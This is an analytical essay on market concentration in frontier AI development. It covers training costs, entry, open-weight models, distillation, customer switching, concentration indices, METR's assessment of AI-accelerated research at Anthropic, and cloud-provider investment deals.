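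Recruiting is international as well. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Google gained an entire research team in London when it bought DeepMind in 2014. A large company can offer high pay, scarce computing capacity and help with visas. But governments can make hiring abroad harder. In September 2025 the United States announced a $100,000 fee for new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. China is also keeping more of its researchers. By MacroPolo's figures, the share of top researchers working there rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022.

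AI developers also need people to label data, for example by marking violent passages, and much of this work goes to poorer countries. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label disturbing text, under contracts that set the contractor's own rate at $12.50 an hour. Low wages reduce developers' costs but give the largest developers little advantage, because small ones can hire the same contractors. Size helps more with expensive work, such as difficult examples written by doctors and programmers.

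Trade agreements affect how easily a company can run one service for many countries. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, generally forbids its members to block cross-border transfers of business data or to require companies to keep their computers in the country. The European Union, by contrast, limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and China requires companies to store some kinds of data at home. Such restrictions can protect local firms, but complying with many sets of rules is a fixed cost. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $100 billion of sales will hardly notice, while one with $100 million will probably stay out of some markets.

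Countries also commit to protecting the intellectual property that makes software worth selling abroad. UNCTAD counted 205 provisions in digital-economy treaties that require adherence to the World Trade Organization's intellectual-property agreement, compared with four on fostering digital skills.

### Superstar firms

The five largest digital multinationals raised their share of the top 100's sales from 21 to 48 percent between the 2017 and 2025 editions of UNCTAD's ranking, and their share of assets from 17 to 35 percent. The sales data are for 2015 and 2023. Between those years, the average company's sales grew from $8 billion to $32 billion, so the leaders' share rose while total sales roughly quadrupled. UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk* (2025) presents the leaders' rising share as a sign of growing dominance.

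The real increase was probably smaller. Amazon and Google alone had sales of about $182 billion in 2015, which is more than 21 percent of the total for 100 companies averaging $8 billion each, so the starting figure of 21 percent looks too low. UNCTAD also changed its criteria between the two editions, and Apple, which makes nearly 12 percent of the top 100's sales, now appears on both UNCTAD's digital list and its list of hardware and telecommunications companies. The 100 companies also do not form a single market. The top five in 2025 include JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that hardly competes with Microsoft.

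*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used broader data from the US Economic Census, conducted every five years, to follow 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. The sectors covered make up about 80 percent of American employment and output. On average, the four largest firms in an industry gained a larger share of its sales, as did the 20 largest, and the industry's HHI rose. Employment became concentrated more slowly than sales, so leading firms gained sales without hiring in proportion.

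Their explanation is that globalisation and new technology shift sales toward the most productive firms, which they call superstars. Suppose ten countries each have one maker of a product, with unit costs ranging from $5 to $14 in $1 steps. All ten can survive behind high trade barriers. If trade brings the price down to $8, six close and four remain. The world now has fewer firms, but buyers in each country can choose from four instead of one.

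Superstar firms spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages than other firms do, so their growth can reduce the share of national income that goes to workers. Autor and colleagues found that labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. This was largely because sales shifted towards superstar firms; the share changed little at the typical firm. But their evidence that globalisation caused the fall is weak, and technology may have mattered more. Labour's share fell no further in manufacturing industries more exposed to foreign competition, and it also fell in retail and utilities, which trade little across borders.

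Another possible cause is weaker antitrust enforcement. Autor and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because productivity and innovation tended to grow faster in industries that were becoming more concentrated, and because Europe had similar trends despite tougher enforcement. However, Akimitsu reports that Gustavo Grullon and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, with higher profit margins but no gain in efficiency. Thomas Philippon also compared America with Europe, but concluded that weaker enforcement had made American markets less competitive. The European comparison is inconclusive because economists disagree about whether European markets followed the same path as American ones.

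### The dispute over markups

A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups from the accounts of American companies since 1955. They found that the average rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in recent years. At those rates, a product costing $100 to make would have sold for $121 in 1980 and $161 more recently. The median firm's markup did not change, but a minority of firms with very high markups raised them further, and sales shifted toward high-markup firms.

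High markups do not always mean high profits. In the entry model above, serving another customer costs nothing, so any price is an enormous markup, yet firms only break even after paying their fixed costs. An economy with more software would have higher markups even if competition were as strong as before. De Loecker and colleagues reply that markups rose more than overhead costs did, and that the average profit rate rose from 1 to 8 percent.

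The estimates are also in doubt. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on the study, found that the result depended on unreported restrictions that removed 27 percent of the available observations. When they put those observations back, markups rose much less until late in the period, and nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance companies. This finding is a serious problem for any claim that market power has risen across the whole economy. The original authors responded to an earlier version of the comment, and the critics wrote a rejoinder. De Loecker and Eeckhout still hold in a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that market power has risen since 1980, both in the United States and worldwide.

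Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems because researchers can learn how each industry works. Nathan Miller, one of the critics, reviewed several such studies in *Rising Market Power*, published in Network Law Review. He found that technological advances explained most of the changes over the decades, though their effects on competition varied.

### Fewer firms nationally, more choice locally

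Carl Shapiro's objection, that efficient firms may be winning customers from worse ones, also applies to the superstar findings. Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that an industry's profits can rise for the same reason, even while customers are better off. Autor and colleagues found faster productivity growth in industries that were becoming more concentrated, which fits this account. Harm could still follow later, because a firm that won its position fairly can use it to keep rivals out.

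Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu go further, writing that the usual concentration measures are "not informative regarding market power. Period." *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, quotes them. As an example, it notes that the official category for software publishers groups mobile apps with desktop operating systems, which no customer would treat as alternatives. ITIF also found that many industries look much less concentrated when imports are included, since an American carmaker competes with foreign ones.

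Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration was rising nationally but falling locally, and used a database of individual American workplaces to look for the reason. When one of an industry's largest firms opened a new site, local concentration fell and stayed lower, so the expansion of big firms helped cause both trends. Retail may be an exception. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used census data on what stores sold and found that local retail concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration.

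Lanier Benkard, Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang looked at narrow product markets instead. They used data on which brands Americans bought, grouped products that buyers would treat as substitutes and counted brands with the same owner together. The median HHI in these markets fell between 1994 and 2019, as Akimitsu notes, although about 42 percent of them still counted as highly concentrated under the rules of the time. Across broad sectors, however, they found that concentration rose. They attribute both trends to a fall in the cost of expanding into neighbouring markets. As efficient firms enter one another's markets, buyers of each product get more choice, while the same large firms take over more of the economy.

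Something similar has happened in AI, where a food delivery company and a rocket company now train advanced models. Buyers therefore have more developers to choose from, even though some of the new competitors are already giants in other industries. But while a supermarket chain that grows nationally can bring new competition to a town, an AI developer that sells online reaches Boston and Nairobi at the same time. Outside China, buyers in most countries choose from nearly the same list. If that list gets shorter, there are few separate local markets where choice could still increase.

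## The cost of a frontier model and how many developers it leaves room for

The length of that list depends largely on the cost of training a model good enough to be on it. In April 2024, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) described the market as concentrated, largely because training cost so much. In 2023, 69 percent of spending on generative AI had gone to products that ran on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's products. By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra published a revised version, 16 developers had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The revision describes fierce competition, but its analysis of costs is almost unchanged.

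### What a model costs

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a frontier model into three parts. The largest is pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The developer pays this fixed cost once per model. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job and adds a smaller fixed cost for each application. A healthcare company might fine-tune a model on its own treatment records. The third part, running the model each time someone uses it, costs little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what OpenAI spent to produce them.

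One pre-trained model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code. A company that wants to offer the best coding assistant and nothing else would therefore pay about as much for pre-training as a company that sells all three services, but would have fewer customers to spread that cost across.

Over the 15 years to 2024, developers increased the compute behind leading models by a factor of 4.1 a year. Spending on that compute grew more slowly, by a factor of 3.09 a year, because each dollar bought about a third more computing every year. At that rate, spending doubles about every seven months. Korinek and Vipra note that if this growth continued, a model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, although no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

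Estimates for individual models vary widely. The April version cited an Epoch AI estimate of $630 million for Google's first Gemini model, about three-quarters of it for compute. The November version cited a newer Epoch AI estimate of $130 million for the compute. If costs multiplied by 3.09 each year from 2023, a model would cost $1.7 trillion in 2030 starting from $630 million, or $350 billion starting from $130 million. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI spread the price of the chips over their working lives and found slower growth, of about 2.4 times a year since 2016.

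Most such estimates count only the compute for the final training run, but the experiments that come before it can cost more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and that less than half of that went to the final runs of the models it released. A rival that wants to match OpenAI year after year has to pay for research too, including the ideas that fail.

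Building a frontier model also takes people and data. Researchers like to work where they have plenty of compute and talented colleagues, so a newcomer often has to pay them extra to leave a leading developer. Free data has become scarcer. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked the software OpenAI used to collect text. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, which AI models generate, but producing it takes more compute.

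Companies' accounts give more recent totals. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

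These sums overstate what a newcomer would need before its first sale, because they include the cost of answering customers' requests, which rises with sales. They also suggest that running a model is no longer a minor expense, especially now that models work on one task for hours. Economies of scale weaken as serving customers makes up a larger share of the total cost.

### When costs grow faster than the market

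The entry formula derived earlier shows roughly how rising costs affect the number of developers. A market of size S with fixed cost F has room for √(S/F) − 1 firms. If S is 100 and F is 1, there is room for nine.

Suppose the fixed cost triples every year, close to the historical rate, while the market doubles. After three years the fixed cost is 27 times as high and the market only eight times as large:

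√(800/27) − 1 ≈ 4.4

There is now room for four firms. After six years there would not quite be room for two. The result changes completely with other growth rates:

| Fixed cost grows each year by a factor of | Market grows each year by a factor of | S/F after three years | Room for how many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 51 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 162 | 11 |

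Rising training costs leave room for fewer developers only if those costs grow faster than the market. If the market grows faster, it can support more developers even while training costs rise sharply. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will grow faster.

Recently the market has much more than doubled each year. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eight times. The last two rows of the table combine the 2024 and 2025 figures with the growth in Anthropic's compute spending. These rows are only illustrations, because revenue depends on prices as well as the size of the market, and not all compute spending is a fixed cost. But they suggest that the number of developers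 the market has room for was recently somewhere between shrinking moderately and growing.

Revenue cannot keep growing at such rates for long. Todd attributes the acceleration to Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold a year. If revenue growth slows before growth in training costs does, the first row of the table becomes the more realistic one.

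The formula also takes the fixed cost as given, but developers choose how much to spend. Revenue pays for more compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. If rivals use all their extra income to outspend one another, costs will rise as fast as the market. This is Sutton's case of endogenous costs, shown in the second row of the table, where the market and the fixed cost both triple and the number of firms stays at nine.

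Developers also have little time to recover what they spend. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If a model earned $1 billion above its running costs in its first quarter, and that margin shrank at the same pace while use stayed constant, it would earn about $2.1 billion over its lifetime, more than nine-tenths of it in the first year. In practice cheaper models attract more use, which makes the decline less steep. Even so, a developer cannot rely on income from an old model for long, and has to find the money for the next one almost at once.

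### Weaker network effects than platforms

AI models have the same cost structure as digital platforms but much weaker network effects. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a letter gains almost nothing when a neighbour starts using it. In the tipping model described earlier, a small lead fades when network effects are this weak.

Network effects could grow if chatbots become places where other companies do business. OpenAI began letting outsiders build custom versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, and within a year they had built more than a hundred thousand, some of them linked to shops or travel services. If the choice of services attracts customers, who in turn attract more businesses, ChatGPT will work much more like a delivery app.

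AI has data feedback loops, in which a developer can use its users' conversations to find where its model fails and train the next one to do better. But Korinek and Vipra say these data are not the main source of improvements in quality. Google's search engine depended on its users' clicks much more than AI models depend on these conversations.

Customers tend to stay with both kinds of product out of inertia. Many people keep using the first chatbot they tried, and a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations also make switching harder, because a rival's chatbot starts with no information about the user, as a new thermostat does.

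### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, so a developer with better internal models than its rivals can make its next model faster. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop, and search engines and online marketplaces have no real equivalent. If further progress does not become too difficult too quickly, the leader's advantage may keep growing. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could cite Google's announcement that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code, but there was little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research.

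Much better evidence appeared in November 2026. A small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and compute, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

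METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

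The estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve quickly on those without becoming equally good at choosing which research to pursue.

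Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help its rivals move faster. This explanation is some evidence that knowing how to automate research gives a developer an advantage. Before ChatGPT, most developers published their methods fairly freely, and newcomers could learn from them.

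METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

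Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and the growth of compute has not changed, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, tripling discoveries takes nine times as much labour.

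Cotra then allows for the easiest ideas running out first and arrives at very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her figure depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments.

Faster research at the leading company does not necessarily lengthen its lead. Suppose a follower is six months behind at the old pace of progress. If both companies double their speed, the follower needs only three months to reach the leader's present position. If only the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows from six months' worth of old-pace progress to 18 months' worth after a year. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it does not show which of these is happening.

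Other developers are certainly trying to do the same. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That measures how much AI they use, not how much faster they work. Smaller developers can get part of the benefit by renting the leading models. But the leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, and they can use far more compute on their own research than a paying customer could afford.

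### How new developers get in

Some newcomers have reached the frontier quickly. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, started in March 2023 and had one of the top three models 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. In January 2025, about 18 months after its founding, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best.

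Both companies had unusually rich backers, a billionaire in one case and a hedge fund in the other. Inflection AI, a venture-backed start-up, ranked fourth in Vipra and Korinek's comparison of developers in February 2024. In March, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Korinek and Vipra think that rising investment requirements contributed to this deal and similar ones. New developers could therefore enter the market in those years, but technical ability did not guarantee them enough money to stay.

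A newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them. In December 2024, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million. It based this on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and left out earlier research and experiments. Renting helps most with short projects, because the developer stops paying when training ends. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips for years usually has to commit in advance, which makes renting close to a fixed cost.

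Newcomers also attract customers with low prices, as Chinese developers have done on OpenRouter, the marketplace for programmers. But low prices make it harder to recover the cost of training, so this competition can later drive a new developer out of business. The industry seemed to be heading towards such failures in 2024, when many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs.

Anthropic's recent accounts look healthier, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion spent on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if all of that spending had gone to serving customers, revenue would have exceeded the cost of serving them by 82 percent. At least one developer can therefore charge well above its running costs despite its rivals. That helps pay for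 training, but it is also what one would expect if the company were gaining market power.

### Open-weight models and copied answers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A company that starts from such a model can skip pre-training and pay only for fine-tuning and use. Giving away its Llama models made sense for Meta because its main income came from advertising, which free models did not reduce, and because its first Llama was too far behind the frontier to sell well. Korinek and Vipra write that competition had pushed the price to zero. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights.

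Open weights do not directly increase the number of companies at the frontier, because a business that adapts someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Their main effect is to limit what frontier developers can charge, because customers always have a cheap alternative. The strength of that limit depends on the quality of the alternative. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. By October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. More recent warnings that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind suggest the gap can widen again.

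Distillation is another shortcut for followers. They send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar replies. In March 2023 a Stanford University team made a small chatbot called Alpaca this way for less than $600. The team started with Meta's first Llama and trained it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that early models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style, which impressed human raters, but did little to close the gap in factual knowledge. Distillation has worked better for reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved several small open models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most generated by its own R1 model.

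Leading developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If developers get better at stopping such copying, or wait longer to release their best models, followers will find it harder to keep up. Distillation can help a follower stay close to the frontier, but it offers no obvious way to overtake the model being copied.

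### Do customers switch?

Many businesses already use several models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37 percent used five or more, up from 29 percent a year earlier. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin used OpenRouter data to show that applications on the platform commonly used several models. Some new models mainly took customers from rivals, while others attracted new use. Programmers adopted new models quickly, and use stabilised within weeks.

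Using several models is easier than replacing one with another. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, a shareholder in Anthropic, found that only 11 percent of the business teams it surveyed had changed provider in the past year. Two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same provider. A company that has tested its software with one model has to test it again with another, though common technical standards make this quicker.

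Lower prices alone did not lead many customers to switch to open models in 2025. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models typically reached about 90 percent of the performance of closed ones at a small fraction of the price, but had only about a fifth of the use on OpenRouter. This could be inertia, but the last 10 percent of performance may be worth a lot to customers if it determines whether their programs work.

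Usage then changed sharply, and by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, Akimitsu reports. The programmers there were clearly not locked in. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and it likely attracts people who want to switch. Most people who use a chatbot at home or at work never see such a marketplace, and we can learn little about them from these surveys and usage data.

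### Counting use and counting models

Concentration looks low in the most recent measurements. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 from each provider's share of use on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19 percent and no other reached 16 percent. A market of about nine equal-sized firms would have the same HHI, which is well below the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the calculation leaves out the squared shares of the smallest providers, which OpenRouter reports only as a group.

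The 2023 spending figures give a very different result. OpenAI's models had 69 percent of the market, 39 percent through ChatGPT and 30 percent through Microsoft's products. They alone contribute 4,761 points if one counts the two together, or 2,421 if one counts them separately. Either way the market was highly concentrated, and the fall to 1,149 seems very large.

Part of the fall comes from a change in what is measured. The first set of figures counts spending across the whole market, while the second counts activity on one marketplace, OpenRouter, where cheap models do best. Chinese developers lead in use there but, as noted earlier, earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so an index based on revenue would give those two companies much more weight. Two sellers with 30 percent each bring a market to at least 1,800 points, whatever the shares of the rest.

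Akimitsu also gives an index of about 490 for developers in 2025, equivalent to some 20 firms of equal size. The index is calculated from Epoch AI's list of 164 models released that year and measures each developer's share by the number of models it released. A developer could therefore raise its share by releasing three small models instead of one large one. The source labels these as frontier models, but it is very unlikely that all 164 were among the most capable in the world.

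An index based on release counts reveals little about the frontier. If 20 developers each release one model, the index is 500, almost exactly the figure for 2025. But if three of those models each earn 30 percent of all revenue and the other 17 share the remaining 10 percent, the index by revenue is about 2,700.

The country figures have a similar weakness. The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July, so the latest jump may not last. China and the United States clearly dominate. In 2025, China released 48 percent of the models on the list and the United States 41 percent, and these shares together contribute just under 4,000 points to that year's index.

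### Two readings of the same market

David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, saw no monopoly problem in August 2025. He argued that five American companies were competing hard at the frontier, with models of similar ability that kept overtaking one another. He thought this would be impossible if one of them had begun the runaway self-improvement that some people had predicted, though he added that the situation could change. Much of what followed supports his view that the market was competitive, including Moonshot AI's arrival near the top and the continuing fall in prices.

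People who expect concentration can accept nearly all of these facts. Many platform markets also had low prices and a crowd of entrants before one or a few companies came to dominate them, and investors are still funding much of the development of frontier models. They expect rising research budgets to gradually exclude companies without large revenues of their own, and those revenues already go mainly to a few developers. AI-accelerated research would then make the leaders harder to catch. Korinek and Vipra share the concern about the future, but they say there would be little reason to worry if competition stayed as fierce as it was in 2024.

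The readings differ most on how long a lead will last. GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year, and no model since has led Epoch AI's capabilities index for much more than three months. If AI-accelerated research is giving one developer a lasting advantage, leads should start to lengthen. Public rankings might be slow to show this because they cover only released models. METR's evidence of Anthropic's acceleration came partly from models that were not yet public.

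## What platform companies bring to AI, and how other developers depend on them

A developer must pay for its next model before that model earns anything. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory can draw on their parent companies' huge advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such parent, and platform companies supplied much of their early funding and nearly all of their computing capacity. Microsoft, Amazon and Google therefore profit from models that compete with their own.

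### What Google and Meta start with

A platform company's most obvious advantage is cash. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion in 2025, before spending on new buildings and equipment. A start-up that wants $10 billion has to persuade investors and give them part of the company. Alphabet's managers can decide to spend that much themselves, and outside shareholders cannot easily stop them. At the end of 2023, Google's two founders held 51.5 percent of the votes, according to *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report by the economist Cecilia Rikap for the British think tank Common Wealth.

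Much of this cash now goes into data centres. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026, several times what they spent in 2021. In February, Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion over the year and Alphabet between $175 billion and $185 billion. Even the richest companies have started to need outside funding. Alphabet's planned spending was more than its operations had brought in the year before, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that by June Google had announced plans to raise another $80 billion for AI.

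This spending has made ownership of compute more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google had about 25 percent, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100s, and the other four averaged 11 or 12 percent each. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Nearly four-fifths of Google's compute came from TPUs, chips that it designs itself. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia and pay its profit margin on each chip.

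The share of the world's AI computing power that a company owns can be very different from the share its AI laboratory uses. If Google's five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million. The last column below divides Epoch AI's estimates of use by 20 million.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Approximate share of world total (percent) |
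|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3 |

These shares are probably a little low, because some of the 20 million may not have been running yet. Epoch AI separately put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation. The table also suggests that DeepMind used only about a third of Google's compute. Google used the rest to rank advertisements, answer searches and serve cloud customers, including Anthropic. When compute is scarce, Google has to choose between using it for its own models and renting it to a rival.

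User data have mattered less so far. Google owns YouTube, the largest collection of video in the world, but in 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Data on a public website are hard to keep from competitors. Private emails and calendars are much easier to protect, and they become valuable when an AI system handles everyday tasks for someone.

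Platform companies also find it hard to keep skilled staff, and they have trained many of the people who went on to compete with them. Rikap argues that the largest technology companies have captured most AI talent, partly by paying academics who keep their university posts. But all eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, later left the company, and several founded AI start-ups. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

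A platform company can also offer a new model to billions of people immediately. More than three billion people use one of Meta's apps every day, and Google can add AI answers to the search page that people already visit. This reach does not guarantee paying customers. By January 2026 Microsoft had sold businesses 15 million subscriptions to its Copilot assistant, compared with 450 million for the office software it works with. ChatGPT reached about a billion users without an existing platform to promote it.

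Microsoft and Amazon have all five of these assets, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, their AI laboratories are much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Both companies reached the frontier mainly by investing in outside laboratories.

### How a cloud investment works

In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had used its legal powers to obtain the companies' internal documents, and the study gave the clearest public account of how such deals work. It did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

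The cloud provider begins by investing. It may buy shares or, as Amazon did with its first $8 billion in Anthropic, lend money through convertible notes, which later turn into shares. Some of the investment may be credit for computing time rather than cash, as part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was.

In return, the developer commits to spending much of the money on the provider's cloud. Suppose a provider invests $5 billion, and the developer spends $4 billion of it on computing that costs the provider $2.4 billion to supply. The provider makes $1.6 billion on the computing, so shares priced at $5 billion have cost it $3.4 billion. It can also report $4 billion of extra cloud sales, which may please its own shareholders. The developer gets chips it might not otherwise have been able to obtain.

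The contract may then limit where else the developer can buy computing or sell its models. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for more than five years. Amazon agreed to be Anthropic's main provider rather than its only one, and Anthropic kept using Google's chips.

The partners also share revenue in ways that make their accounts hard to compare. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 as revenue when a customer paid Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model, and Microsoft paid for the computing. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue, then pays for the computing and gives the provider a share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes both arrangements. A sale of the same size could therefore add five times as much revenue to Anthropic's accounts as to OpenAI's.

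Finally, the provider gets access to the developer's models and often to confidential information. According to Rikap, Microsoft had ChatGPT's technology months before the public did and built it into its own software ahead of rivals. FTC staff worried that partners could learn technical and business secrets unavailable to other companies. They also thought the deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers and leave less computing capacity and fewer engineers for everyone else.

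### How the contracts loosened

Most of OpenAI's exclusive commitments to Microsoft have since ended. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer to supply new capacity. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI restructured. The restructuring left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company, a licence to its technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of cloud services. In April 2026 the two companies made the licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider.

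OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon days after the October agreement. The Financial Times column *AI poses a new antitrust problem* criticised the deal for tying the best-known AI start-up to a dominant cloud company. It did, but it also gave OpenAI a serious alternative to Microsoft. Having several suppliers protects a developer against any one of them, but not against a general shortage of computing capacity.

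Anthropic's commitments have grown even faster. The figures in the table come from the brokerage Webull, the news site Parameter and AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. These sources are less reliable than the companies' own filings, but they cover both sides of each deal.

| Cloud provider | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | More than $100 billion over ten years |
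| Google | Up to $40 billion | $200 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic has now promised to pay these providers three to six times as much as they have offered to invest, so most of the money will have to come from its customers or other investors. Critics often call such deals circular, because the investor's money comes back as revenue. That description was fair in 2023 but is less so now.

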